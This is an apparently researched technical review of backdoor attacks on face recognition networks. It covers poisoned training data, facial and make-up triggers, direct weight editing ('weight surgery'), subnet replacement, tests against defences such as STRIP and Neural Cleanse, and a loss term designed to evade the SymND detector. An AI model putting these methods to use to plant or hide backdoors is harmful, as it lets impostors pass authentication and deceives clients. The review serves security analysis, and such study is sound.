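All these attacks rely on changed-label poisoning, which a reviewer who knows the people can catch. For example, anyone in the office would notice an accountant's photograph labelled as the director. Clean-label poisoning avoids this because the attacker puts the sticker only on the director's own photographs and leaves their labels unchanged.

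In the company example, the loss on such a photograph is about 0.009 instead of 10, because the director's face already predicts the director's name. Training therefore does little to make the classifier rely on the sticker. When an impostor wears the sticker, it has to outweigh another person's face, and no training image required that. The attacker is also limited to the 100 photographs of the director.

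Clean-label attacks have had mixed results on faces. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) tested two of them on three network designs for comparison with their own attack. SIG overlays a faint wave pattern, and Refool imitates a reflection in glass. On photographs of 62 people, neither attack succeeded more than 32% of the time on any design. On a larger set of 270 people with 500 photographs each, success rates ranged from 16% to 100% for SIG and from 46% to 99% for Refool. A plain white square with changed labels succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on both sets and all three designs.

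Sun and colleagues conclude that clean-label attacks don't work on face recognition, but both clean-label attacks almost always worked on one of the three designs, VGG-16, when it was trained on the larger dataset. The comparison between attacks may also be uneven. The paper reports a 10% poisoning rate for every attack, but a clean-label attack with a single target can poison only that person's photographs, which make up 1.6% of the smaller dataset and 0.4% of the larger.

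### Triggers made of the face itself

*FaceHack* tested two kinds of facial trigger. The first was a filter from FaceApp, a phone app that can make people look older, younger, made-up or smiling, applied to photographs of ten celebrities. These attacks were one-to-one, meaning the filter worked for only one person. The second was a natural expression in photographs from CelebA, a celebrity dataset, and anyone making that expression was supposed to pass as the target.

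In *MakeupAttack*, the trigger is digital make-up. Sun and colleagues trained a generator, a network that copies the make-up style of a reference picture onto another face. They gave it 16 reference pictures and had it use the best match for each photograph, so that the poisoned images wouldn't all share one obvious feature. Halfway through training the face network, they used it to improve the generator and replaced the poisoned images with better ones.

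| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger filter (*FaceHack*) | 15% | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Smile filter | 15% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Older filter | 15% | 85% | 90.4% |
| Make-up filter | 15% | 68.4% | 93.4% |
| Natural smile (*FaceHack*) | 50% | 90% | 94% |
| Slightly open mouth | 50% | 80% | 96% |
| Arched eyebrows | 50% | 70% | 86% |
| Narrowed eyes | 50% | 60% | 94% |
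| Generated make-up, 62 people (Sun and colleagues) | 10% | 96.0% | 89.4% (89.0% without a backdoor) |
| Generated make-up, 270 people | 10% | 99.8% | 98.4% (98.7% without a backdoor) |

The make-up figures are averages over three network designs. *FaceHack* reports no results for untampered networks, so we can't tell from it how much the backdoors reduce accuracy.

These poisoning rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.05% that was enough for purple sunglasses. A smile looks different on every face, so it is a less consistent signal than a pasted picture. The tiny datasets in *FaceHack* probably also contributed to the higher rates. Each success rate for an expression is based on ten test images, so 70% means the attack worked on seven of them.

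A natural smile is also an impractical trigger because honest employees would smile at the camera too. The system would misidentify them as the director, and someone would notice within days. The clean training images in that experiment showed expressionless faces, and the 94% clean accuracy excludes natural smiles. An attacker would need an expression that people seldom make by accident, but the rarer ones in the experiment worked less well.

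*Embedding Backdoors as the Facial Features* (Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a trigger made of specially designed marks on the eyebrows or beard, intended for places that forbid accessories. On DeepID, the attack's highest success rate was 100%, and the smallest loss of clean accuracy was 0.01%.

The generated make-up has the best results of the facial triggers, but the attacker has to query the network during training and replace the data midway, which a data provider who delivers only once can't do. Sun and colleagues also tested a version without the midway update, and on the smaller dataset its success rate was almost as high, at 95.4%. However, clean accuracy dropped to 85.1%, about four points below that of the untampered network, and a careful client might notice the drop. They applied all the make-up to image files with software, so the results don't show that real make-up on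 a real face would work.

Both teams ran their triggers against published defences:

| Defence | *FaceHack* | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures: looks for an odd group among images with one label | Clearly separated only the open-mouth images | Poisoned and clean images overlapped |
| Activation clustering: groups images by the network's internal values | Caught 68% of smile-filter and 60% of open-mouth images, at most 10% of the rest | – |
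| Input fuzzing: adds noise to drown the trigger | Corrected 25–100% of filtered images and 10–20% of expressions, but clean accuracy fell to 22–71% | – |
| STRIP: blends the input with other images and watches whether the answer changes | Caught no filtered images and 0–30% of expressions | No threshold separated poisoned from clean images |
| Neural Cleanse: tries to reconstruct the trigger | Named the right target in one network out of eight | The reconstructed trigger was too large to look suspicious |
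| NNoculation: retrains on noisy images | Never got success below 10% while keeping clean accuracy within 5 points | – |
| SentiNet: maps which parts of the image drive the answer | – | The maps highlighted the face in general |
| Fine-pruning: removes suspect neurons | – | Removed the backdoor only at the expense of clean accuracy |
| CLP: removes suspect channels, using no data | – | Weakened the backdoor but badly damaged clean accuracy |

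*FaceHack* is a little harsh in presenting its results as a failure of every defence. STRIP and Neural Cleanse look for triggers that work on everybody, so they had little chance of detecting filters that worked for only one person. NNoculation cut the success rate of the narrowed-eyes trigger to 20% and kept clean accuracy at 92% or more. The target was 10%, but with ten test images the difference is one or two pictures. The team discussed another defence, ABS, but didn't run it because its developers had released a version for only one unrelated image dataset.

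### A fixed list of names

All these face experiments attacked closed-set networks, which choose from a fixed list of names. The list had ten names in the *FaceHack* filter experiments, 1,283 in those of Chen and colleagues and 2,622 in the original VGG-Face. An open-set client discards the layer that holds the names. In their VGG-Face tests, Chen and colleagues trained only that layer on the poisoned data, so discarding it would have removed the backdoor completely.

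It might not help with a network that learned from poisoned data throughout. Gu and colleagues found neurons before the final layers that responded only to the trigger, and in a face network such neurons could still affect the embedding. Liu and colleagues came closest to checking this. They used their backdoored network to compare clean photographs of people outside its training set, and it was right 91.6% of the time, the same as before the attack. They did not test whether two strangers wearing the trigger would match.

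## Can a backdoor work on people the network never saw in training?

After an open-set client discards the classifying layer, a backdoor like the green sticker can still work only if the sticker also changes the embedding, and does so in the same way for people outside the training data.

Training with a margin loss makes such a change likely. With ArcFace, a person's score depends only on the angle between the embedding and that person's column of weights, so training raises the director's score by turning a sticker wearer's embedding towards the director's column. Suppose the embeddings of everyone wearing the sticker end up within 25 degrees of that column. The embeddings of two strangers wearing it are then at most 50 degrees apart, and their cosine is at least 0.64. If the embeddings deviate from the column in unrelated directions, the cosine is cos 25° × cos 25°, or 0.82. Both figures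 are above a threshold of 0.6. Deleting the column does not prevent the match, because the matcher compares the two embeddings with each other.

That is enough for the two-step attack, in which an accomplice enrols wearing the trigger. The margin should also help, because it makes training cluster the triggered faces as tightly as photographs of one person. But the first experiments on the question produced poor results for the attacker.

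### Backdoors trained on a hundred people

Voth and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers in the conventional way on between 5 and 100 people, then used them for open-set recognition. They tested FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and QMagFace, a variant of MagFace. The table gives results on WebFace, one of their two test sets, after training on 100 people. The first figure in each cell is the network's rejection rate for genuine pairs without the trigger, and the second is the share of triggered faces it failed to match with the target. Both were measured at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Dashes mark two results that are inconsistent in the published tables.

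| Trigger | FaceNet | ArcFace | MagFace | QMagFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital sunglasses | 77% / 90% | 57% / 23% | 83% / 95% | 91% / 93% |
| Physical sunglasses | 70% / – | 51% / 54% | 53% / 82% | 56% / 81% |
| Hat | 68% / 80% | 52% / 27% | 56% / 76% | – |
| Red square | 83% / 97% | 66% / 35% | 88% / 99% | 95% / 99% |

No client would accept a system that rejects more than half of its genuine users. Even the weakest clean extractor that Le Roux and colleagues measured rejected only 16.7% at the same false match rate, though on a different test set. The backdoors mostly failed too, but ArcFace matched 77% of faces in digital sunglasses to the target, so it handled the trigger far better than ordinary faces.

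Voth and colleagues conclude that closed-set attacks don't carry over to open-set recognition. The small number of people in training is at least part of the reason. On their other test set, LFW, with digital sunglasses as the trigger, ArcFace's error on clean faces fell from 97.5% after training on 5 people to 59.1% after training on 100, and its error on triggered faces fell from 72.4% to 29.5%. Commercial extractors learn from tens of thousands of people, so these results can't rule out that ordinary poisoning would work on them. MagFace doesn't fit the pattern, since its error on triggered faces rose from 83.3% to 93.1% with the same increase in training people.

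The team's own solution was a new loss function, Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. Dane's bachelor's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2023), describes an early version with two parts. One rewards the network for behaving normally when there is no trigger, and the other rewards the malicious behaviour when there is one. Dane, who also co-wrote the later paper, calls the attack highly effective. It requires the attacker to control the loss function.

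### Poisoned data is enough

Le Roux and colleagues then showed that the attacker doesn't need to change the loss. They trained clean extractors of five designs for another 70 passes through MS1MV2, which had 85,000 people instead of 100. For the changed-label attack, they added the trigger to a random 5% of the images and relabelled them all as one person. For the clean-label attack, they added it only to images of that person. They then removed the classifying layer and counted how often two different people matched when both wore the trigger. The ranges below give the lowest and highest results on seven test sets.

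| Extractor | Changed labels, patch or stripes | Clean labels, patch | Clean labels, stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 100% | 0.5–7.3% | 9.4–33.9% |
| IRSE50 | 100% | 1.6–13.7% (training failed) | 36.4–59.6% |
| MobileFaceNet | 100% | 0.1–3.5% | 24.9–61.9% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.1–2.5% | 6.0–22.8% |
| RobFaceNet | 100% | 0.3–6.0% | 44.1–83.8% |

With changed labels, the attack succeeded every time on every network and every test set. At 1 false match in 1,000 on IJB-B, seven of the ten changed-label networks rejected fewer genuine users than the clean versions. In those cases, a client choosing between the two would have picked the backdoored version, though its improvement probably came from the extra 70 passes of training.

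These extractors had already learned to recognise faces before they were exposed to the trigger. But a client who trains from scratch on poisoned data would not be safer. When Le Roux and colleagues trained networks this way, the networks typically learned to match triggered faces sooner than they learned to recognise ordinary people.

The clean-label results are harder to interpret. The small patch of coloured dots seems to have had no effect because, as in closed-set networks, the target's face already predicts the target's name. The paper gives the clean-label poisoning rate as 30%. If this means 30% of the target's own images, the attacker altered about 20 photographs, since each person has an average of 68. It can't mean 30% of the whole dataset, which contains 5.8 million images.

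Some of the clean-label attack's apparent success may have nothing to do with poisoning, because stripes across the whole face can make a network match different people even if nobody has tampered with it. With only 20 photographs, the attack appeared to make strangers with stripes on their faces match 84% of the time on RobFaceNet. But in the team's later pipeline tests, which used a looser threshold, clean extractors matched different people with stripes between 21% of the time (IRSE50) and 96% of the time (RobFaceNet).

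The same doubt applies to a third trigger, a mask pattern, which reached 100% on MobileFaceNet even with clean labels. The pattern comes from a face covering in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) that works on untampered networks. The study tested the covering on six recognition models, five commercial services and three internet-connected devices. In the pipeline tests, a version of the pattern made 97% of different-person pairs match on a clean MobileFaceNet, so poisoning could add little.

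The changed-label results with the small patch don't have this problem. In the pipeline tests, clean extractors matched different people wearing a similar patch at most 12% of the time, and usually less than 5%. The increase from there to 100% in the changed-label results is the best evidence that poisoned data alone can put a backdoor into an open-set network.

### How many poisoned images does it take?

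Someone might notice if 5% of the images carried a trigger, so Le Roux and colleagues lowered the rate step by step on MobileFaceNet, using the patch and changed labels. Their training adjusted the weights after each batch of 1,024 images. At a poisoning rate of $\beta$, a batch contains an average of $1{,}024\beta$ poisoned images, and the chance that it contains none is $(1-\beta)^{1024}$.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images in MS1MV2 | Average per batch | Batches with none | Attack success rate |
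|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 290,000 | 51 | almost 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 58,000 | 10 | almost 0% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 29,000 | 5 | 0.6% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.1% | 5,800 | 1 | 36% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.05% | 2,900 | 0.5 | 60% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.01% | 580 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.4–4.2% |

The last row probably shows no backdoor. The same network matched 0.1% to 3.5% of triggered pairs after the failed clean-label attack, so rates of this size look like ordinary false matches on the harder test sets.

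Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the attack collapses because, when too many batches contain no poisoned image, the network forgets the trigger before it sees another example. The batch frequencies only partly support this explanation. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, one batch in every 2.5 contains a poisoned image, and the attack works almost perfectly. At 0.01%, one batch in every 10 does. Forgetting would have to leave the attack intact over the shorter gap but disable it over the longer one.

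Rarity within batches may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the extractor learns to recognise ordinary people who appear much less often. With 85,000 people in the dataset, an average person appears about once in 83 batches. The comparison isn't exact, since the network can use everything it has learned about faces in general to recognise a new photograph of someone, whereas a triggered image conflicts with what it has learned.

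Perhaps 580 images are too few, no matter how training spreads them across batches. Repeating the attack with the same 580 images and batches ten times as large would help distinguish this explanation from forgetting. Each batch would then contain about one poisoned image, as it did at the 0.1% rate, and the attack should recover if forgetting was the cause. All the published extractor results use one batch size, and the series of rates covers one network and one trigger.

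If a backdoor's success depends on the share of training images that are poisoned, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned images for a dataset ten times the size of MS1MV2. If it depends on the number of poisoned images, about 2,900 might be enough for either dataset. An outside trainer doesn't need to know which is true, because they can put a poisoned image into every batch.

### Can a trigger match people who enrolled honestly?

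An attacker without an accomplice could try a one-to-one backdoor, like those Unnervik and colleagues built to test a detection method. The attacker could also edit the network's weights directly, as in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), or attempt a master face attack.

Guo, Tondi and Barni trained their master key backdoor, the master face attack that worked on a Siamese network, on 2.9 million photographs of 8,077 people. They had first removed 564 people who also appeared in the test sets. Half of the training pairs showed the same person and half showed two different people. To poison a pair, they replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same person". The backdoor also responded to photographs of the attacker that were not in the training data, which it must do to work when the attacker stands in front of a camera.

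Their network makes its decision differently from the systems most clients buy. It turns each of the two photographs into a list of 1,792 numbers, takes the absolute difference between the lists, and passes the result through two more trained layers that output the probability of a match. Those layers can learn an exception to the usual rule that a large difference means two different people. For instance, training could make one of the 1,792 numbers large for the attacker's face and near zero for everyone else's. The last layers could then treat a large difference in that number as a match, whoever the other person was.

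An extractor with a cosine threshold leaves no room for such an exception. The attacker's face gets one embedding, and that embedding has to lie close to everyone it is supposed to match. A good extractor spreads people out so widely that two strangers' embeddings are nearly at right angles. If one embedding has a cosine of at least $\delta$ with each of $n$ people who are all at right angles to one another, then

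$$n\,\delta^2\le 1$$

because the squares of those cosines can't add up to more than 1. At a threshold of 0.6, the master face can match at most two such people. At 0.4, it can match six. No choice of trigger gets around this, because the limit comes from where the enrolled people are.

The attacker can do better if people's embeddings are crowded together. If everyone in a group has a cosine similarity of 0.16 with everyone else, an embedding in the middle of the group has a cosine similarity above 0.4 with all of them. But crowding also makes the network worse at telling those people apart.

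The experiments fit this picture. Le Roux and colleagues tried two ways of training master faces into their extractors. One was to add the trigger to random images and shuffle their labels. The other left the labels alone and added a term to the loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\bigl\lVert e_i^{\text{clean}}-e_j^{\text{trigger}}\bigr\rVert^2$$

which pulls $m$ triggered embeddings towards $n$ ordinary ones, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the pull. Pulling an embedding towards everyone at once puts it in the middle, which is close to nobody. With 1,000 people at right angles to one another, the embedding in the middle has a cosine of only 0.03 with each.

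The highest match rate for triggered pairs, 15.2%, came from GhostFaceNetV2 with stripes and shuffled labels, on a test set that pairs frontal photographs with profiles. The same extractor matched 5% of triggered pairs on that test set after the clean-label patch attack, which seems to have had no effect, so the backdoor may have roughly tripled the match rate. None of the other four extractors exceeded 6.3% on any test set.

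On three of the extractors, shuffled labels did the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Triggered faces matched ordinary faces at most 0.1% of the time, less often than untriggered strangers would on the harder test sets. With random labels, no column of weights is correct for a triggered face, so the loss is lowest when the face is equally far from all of them. Triggered faces therefore cluster in a part of the embedding space that no other faces occupy, which ruins the master face attack but is ideal for the two-step attack.

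### Master faces without a backdoor

Researchers have also looked for faces that match many people on clean networks. A few years ago, some generated synthetic faces that appeared to do so, but follow-up studies disputed the result. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those studies the faces worked only on outdated systems, and on modern ones did no better than a random stranger's face, which succeeds at the ordinary false match rate.

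Paik and colleagues revived the idea by using several faces instead of one. Their attacker has up to 30 attempts and uses a different face for each, so the faces only have to match many people collectively. The attacker also needs to know which commercial recognition service the target system runs on, and buys access to the same service.

The service returns a similarity score for any two photographs, and the attacker converts each score into a cosine. The attacker can calculate the embeddings from a table of these cosines, except that the whole set may be rotated by an unknown amount. This doesn't matter, because rotation leaves every angle between embeddings unchanged. The attacker then looks for a small set of points such that as many people as possible lie close enough to at least one of them, and uses further scores from the service to construct a face image for each point.

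With 5 to 30 attempts, this attack succeeded 2.0 to 8.2 times as often as attempts by random strangers at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 1.8 to 9.5 times as often at 1 in 100,000. The team tested open-source networks and systems built on Amazon Rekognition, and the attacker paid the service at most $100.

The absolute success rates are still low. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, thirty random strangers have about a 0.3% chance of a match, so even the largest multiple of that chance is no more than about 2.5%. At 1 in 100,000, the limit is about 0.3%. The attack is useful against a system with thousands of accounts to try, but it is a poor way to get through one particular door. A two-step backdoor is far more reliable, if the attacker can find an accomplice.

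### Encoders that learn without names

Extractors trained with ArcFace learn from photographs labelled by identity, while self-supervised encoders learn from unlabelled photographs, for example by giving similar embeddings to two differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. An attacker therefore can't plant a backdoor in a self-supervised encoder by changing labels, but can retrain a finished encoder to add one and publish the result.

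Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, did this with about 25,000 face images and ten reference photographs of the target. Their main trigger is a pair of digitally thickened eyebrows. If $f$ is the clean encoder, $f'$ the copy under attack, $x$ an ordinary face, $T(x)$ the same face with the trigger, and $r$ a reference photograph, the loss is

$$L=-\cos\bigl(f'(T(x)),f'(r)\bigr)-\cos\bigl(f'(\tilde r),f(r)\bigr)-\cos\bigl(f'(x),f(x)\bigr)+\cos\bigl(f'(T(x)+\Delta),f'(T(x))\bigr)$$

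where $\tilde r$ is a slightly altered version of $r$ and $\Delta$ is random noise. The opening term moves triggered faces towards the target. The two in the middle keep the embeddings of reference photographs and ordinary faces where the clean encoder put them. The last term makes the embedding of a triggered face move a long way when someone adds noise to the picture.

That last term is meant to defeat SymND, a detector designed for this kind of encoder. SymND adds noise to incoming images and flags those whose embeddings hardly change, because noise usually has little effect on the embeddings of images that trigger a backdoor. Without the noise term, SymND's filtering cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 1.2%. With it, the rate was 99.8% both before and after filtering.

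Chen and colleagues tried several other defences, and none gave a client practical protection. DECREE, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, flags an encoder if its measure falls below 0.10. The backdoored encoder scored 0.11, so DECREE missed it. BARBIE flagged every backdoored encoder but also more than half of the clean ones. MIMIC, which trains a replacement encoder to copy the suspicious one, reduced the attack's success rate to between 3% and 46% but also lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points.

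Nearly all of these figures come from classifiers that used the encoder to label a face's race, emotion or age. In the main test, thickened eyebrows made the race classifier output "White". The attacker never saw this classifier, but its task was still closed-set.

In one face-matching test, Chen and colleagues used about 90 people from VGGFace2, a public dataset, and ranked stored photographs by their similarity to a new one. The closest photograph to a triggered face belonged to the target group 11.7% of the time with the clean encoder and 55.8% of the time with the backdoored one. The share of ordinary searches that put the right person first fell from 50.9% to 43.9%.

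The backdoor moved the embeddings of people it had not been trained on. But the target was a demographic group, and resembling a group doesn't let an attacker into any one person's account. The encoder also picked the right person out of 90 only half the time, which is far too inaccurate for a client to use for door access. The ten reference photographs could just as well show a single victim, which would make the attack much more dangerous, but the published tests don't include this case.

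## Can a publisher or host plant a backdoor without training?

The attacks on feature extractors described so far relied mainly on training, with poisoned data or a changed loss. A publisher or host with a finished network can instead edit the weights directly, since they are numbers in a file. The hard part is working out which of the millions of weights to change, and by how much, so that the network makes mistakes about the chosen people and hardly anyone else.

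Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, planted backdoors without training by trial and error. They took an extractor trained on VGGFace2 and picked an impostor and a target. Their program added random amounts to 1% of the weights in the first layer and tested the result on about 10,000 images. It repeated this 300 to 400 times to find the version that most often accepted the impostor as the target without lowering accuracy on everyone else by more than 1.5 percentage points. A couple of hundred rounds took 12 to 18 hours. They tried 150 pairs of people. The system accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time for 38% of the pairs, and at least 40% of the time for 15% of them. The system was weak even before the tampering, with an accuracy of only 88.7%.

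In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir replaced the search with a short calculation, which they call weight surgery. It alters only the last layer and needs no data except photographs of the targeted people. The backdoor has no trigger, so the system errs on ordinary photographs of those people, whatever they wear. The attacker can "shatter" one person, so that photographs of that person no longer match each other, or "merge" two people, so that the system mistakes each for the other.

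In this scenario, the attacker downloads a public network, edits it, and uploads the result as an improved version. Engineers often adapt a network by retraining only its last layer, so a change there gives a client no particular reason to worry. The attacker doesn't need to know the client's threshold or who will enrol.

### Removing one direction

The last layer multiplies the network's internal values by a matrix $W$ to produce the embedding. Weight surgery replaces that matrix with

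$$W'=(I-uu^{\top})W$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. This operation, a projection, deletes whatever part of an embedding lies along $u$ and keeps the rest. The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the network's design stays the same.

The attacker shatters a person by setting $u$ to the direction of that person's mean embedding. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, and four photographs of the target gave (1, 0, 3), (−1, 0, 3), (0, 1, 3) and (0, −1, 3). Any two have a cosine of 0.8 or 0.9, so they match at a threshold of 0.6. Their mean is (0, 0, 3), and projecting along it sets the third number to zero. The photographs become (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), whose cosines are all 0 or −1, so no two of them match. The projection removes what the photographs have in common and leaves only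 their small differences, which point in unrelated directions.

The projection preserves most of what identifies other people. Two photographs of another person, at (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), have a cosine of 0.9 before the projection and 0.95 after it. The side effects are much smaller when each photograph is represented by 512 numbers instead of three, because the projection deletes only one direction in 512. A typical pair of photographs would go from a cosine of 0.8 to about 0.7996.

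The attacker merges two people by projecting every embedding along the difference between their means. For example, if the first person's photographs have embeddings (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1), and the second person's have (0, 3, 1) and (0, 3, −1), the means are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and their difference points along (1, −1, 0). Projecting along that direction replaces the first two numbers of each embedding with their average, so both people's photographs end up at (1.5, 1.5, 1) and (1.5, 1.5, −1).

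| Cosine between | Before | After projecting | After stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1), the same person | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, −1), two people | −0.10 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The projection shortens the part of the embeddings that the photographs share but leaves their differences as large as before, so the merged group is more spread out than either person was. At 0.64 the pairs only just match. Zehavi and colleagues therefore stretch the embeddings by a factor of about 1.41 along the merged direction, which makes the group as tight as each person's photographs were before. Stretching further would make the two people match more reliably but would distort everyone else's embeddings more.

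Merging also avoids the limit on master faces, because it moves the victims' embeddings as well as the attacker's. But an attacker who merged their own face with five victims would also merge the victims with each other, and a client might notice if five employees all began to match one another.

### Results on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues tested two public versions of FaceNet that differ only in their training data. They measured ordinary accuracy on LFW, a standard set of 6,000 photo pairs, and on SLLFW, a harder version in which the pairs of different people show people who look alike. The targets' photos came from a separate collection. The team used 90% of each target's photos to calculate the projection and the rest to test it, and averaged every result over 100 attacks.

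| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after shattering / merging | Success of shattering | Success of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% / 99.30% | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% / 98.33% | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% / 94.66% | 99.48% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% / 92.74% | 99.53% | 67.52% |

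The team then tried cases they expected to be hard. They shattered the ten celebrities with the most photographs, one at a time, and the network failed to match 97.02% to 98.31% of photo pairs showing the same celebrity. They also merged four pairs of people who look very different. Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched in 98.47% of comparisons, and the other three pairs matched almost as often. All four rates were above the 94.82% average for randomly chosen pairs, so looking different doesn't seem to protect people from being merged.

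In most single-backdoor tests, ordinary accuracy fell by less than 0.05 percentage points. Several backdoors can also share a network, even if the attackers don't know about each other. With all ten celebrities shattered in one copy, accuracy on LFW fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, and each backdoor still worked at least 96.39% of the time. With all four pairs merged in one copy, accuracy was 98.98% and the lowest success rate was 97.91%. By contrast, later training can overwrite a backdoor planted through poisoned training.

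These success rates depend on the threshold. The team tested each tenth of the pairs at the threshold that gave the most correct answers on the other nine tenths, whereas a client would usually choose a threshold that gives a fixed false match rate, such as 1 in 10,000. Telling lookalikes apart requires a stricter threshold, which explains why shattering worked better on SLLFW and merging worked much worse. If a client also uses a strict threshold, hiding from its system should be easy, but passing as someone else should succeed less often than the 98% measured for the two actors.

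The choice of targets may also make the method look more effective than it is. Public face datasets contain many celebrities, and the team doesn't report removing people who appeared in the networks' training data. An extractor may group a private person's photographs less tightly, and the attacker may have fewer of them to average.

### What could a client notice?

Defences that look for triggers don't work here because the backdoor has no trigger. There is no pattern for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct, and the image that STRIP checks is an ordinary photograph. Inspecting the training data doesn't help either, because nobody altered it. Accuracy tests would reveal the backdoor only if they included enough photographs of the targeted people.

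A client's own photographs might reveal a backdoor. A police force with two or more pictures of each person on a watchlist could check whether each person's pictures match each other, and a shattered person's pictures would almost always fail. A merger is harder to find this way, because the impostor may not be among the people the client has enrolled.

Basic weight surgery also lowers the rank of the last layer's weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Training leaves enough random variation in the weights that a last layer with 512 outputs is likely to have rank 512. Every projection removes a direction, so one backdoor leaves a rank of 511 and ten leave 502. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the rank quickly. A rank below 512 is therefore a good reason to question the publisher, but a rank of 512 doesn't rule out a backdoor, because Zehavi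 and colleagues also describe a variant that hides this sign.

### Forgetting people on purpose

An operator might have a legitimate reason to make a network stop recognising someone, because data-protection law may give people the right to demand it. Deleting their photographs and retraining isn't enough, since an open-set extractor recognises people it never saw in training. The operator has to deliberately alter the embeddings so that they no longer identify those people.

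Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, proposed training the extractor to push photographs of the same person apart. In the version called hard dispersion, the loss penalises the similarity between each photograph and the most similar other photograph of that person. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Damnatio Memoriae*, compared this with several alternatives, including their own method, the orthonormal frame, which trains the network to map each photograph to its own target direction, nearly at right angles to all the others.

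They started with an extractor trained on 100,000 people and trained it to forget 1,000 others. They used 80% of each of these people's photographs for this training and kept the rest to test whether the forgetting extended to new photographs of the same person. The table gives the share of pairs that matched at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Pairs compared | Original network | Hard dispersion | Orthonormal frame |
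|---|---|---|---|
| Same forgotten person, photographs used in the forgetting | 91.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Same forgotten person, new photographs | 91.2% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Same person, neither trained on nor forgotten | 98.8% | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Two different forgotten people, photographs used in the forgetting | under 0.1% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |

The third row starts higher because the team compared each photograph with an average of several others, which is more reliable than comparing it with just one.

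Neither method fully forgets a person, since about one in nine pairs of new photographs still matches. With hard dispersion, two different forgotten people also matched 1.2% of the time, over a hundred times the intended false match rate. With another of the methods, they matched 26.5% of the time. This should worry a client, because an operator trying to protect people's privacy could make some of them able to pass as each other.

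The orthonormal frame avoids this but reduces accuracy more for everyone else. In searches of a large gallery, at the strict setting, the original network correctly identified 90.2% of photographs of people it was meant to keep recognising. The rate fell to 69.4% after the network forgot 1,000 people with this method, and to 44.7% after it forgot 5,000. The loss was much smaller on two vision transformers, a newer type of network.

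Stored embeddings can undo some of the forgetting. Öztürk and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a forgotten person's known photographs and compared new photographs with the average. The share that matched rose from 1% to 27% for the orthonormal frame and from 12% to 95% for another method. An operator therefore has to delete stored embeddings as well as change the network. Averaging should help less against weight surgery, because shattering removes the direction that an average would recover.

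Öztürk and colleagues call forgetting the opposite of a backdoor because backdoors make a system accept comparisons it should reject. Most do, but shattering a person makes the system reject comparisons it should accept, just as forgetting does. Shattering and forgetting differ in who asked for the change and whether the client knows about it. The methods also suit different numbers of people. Weight surgery removes one of the embedding's 512 directions per person, so it couldn't hide 1,000 unrelated people without destroying the embedding.

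Forgetting also changes the scores of people it isn't aimed at. The team found that their cosine scores shifted by about 0.015 for hard dispersion and 0.10 for the orthonormal frame. Someone who knows the original network's scores could use such a shift to tell that the network has changed, even without knowing whom it forgot. This could help a client of a hosted service, who may see only scores. But this check would probably miss a single shattered person, because one projection typically moves other people's cosines by only about 0.001 to 0.002.

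### Tampering after delivery

A host can edit a network at any time, but other people can sometimes gain access to a running network too. Someone who breaks into the client's server may be able to overwrite the stored weights, and tests that the client ran before installing the network won't detect the change.

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Subnet Replacement*, designed an attack for an intruder who knows the network's design but not its weights. The intruder first trains a very thin network of the same design to do nothing but detect a trigger. The intruder then overwrites an equally thin slice of the client's network with this detector, cuts the slice's links to the rest, and connects its output to the target's name. Large networks have spare capacity, and the slice took up less than 0.05% of the attacked network.

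The team tested this on VGG-Face, retraining its final layers ten times to recognise ten people, using 300 to 500 photographs of each. The attack succeeded over 95% of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than 1%. They also altered a running network in the memory of their own laboratory server, so the method works outside a simulation. The intruder needs permission to write to the network's files or memory, which malicious software on the machine could provide.

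Small networks are harder to attack unnoticed. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) studied the same method more fully in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, attacking classifiers of everyday objects. Typical accuracy on one object dataset fell by 0.24 percentage points for a large network and by 9.37 for a compact one of the kind that phones use. The face test was also closed-set. In an open-set extractor, the planted slice would have to change the embedding instead, and neither study tried that.

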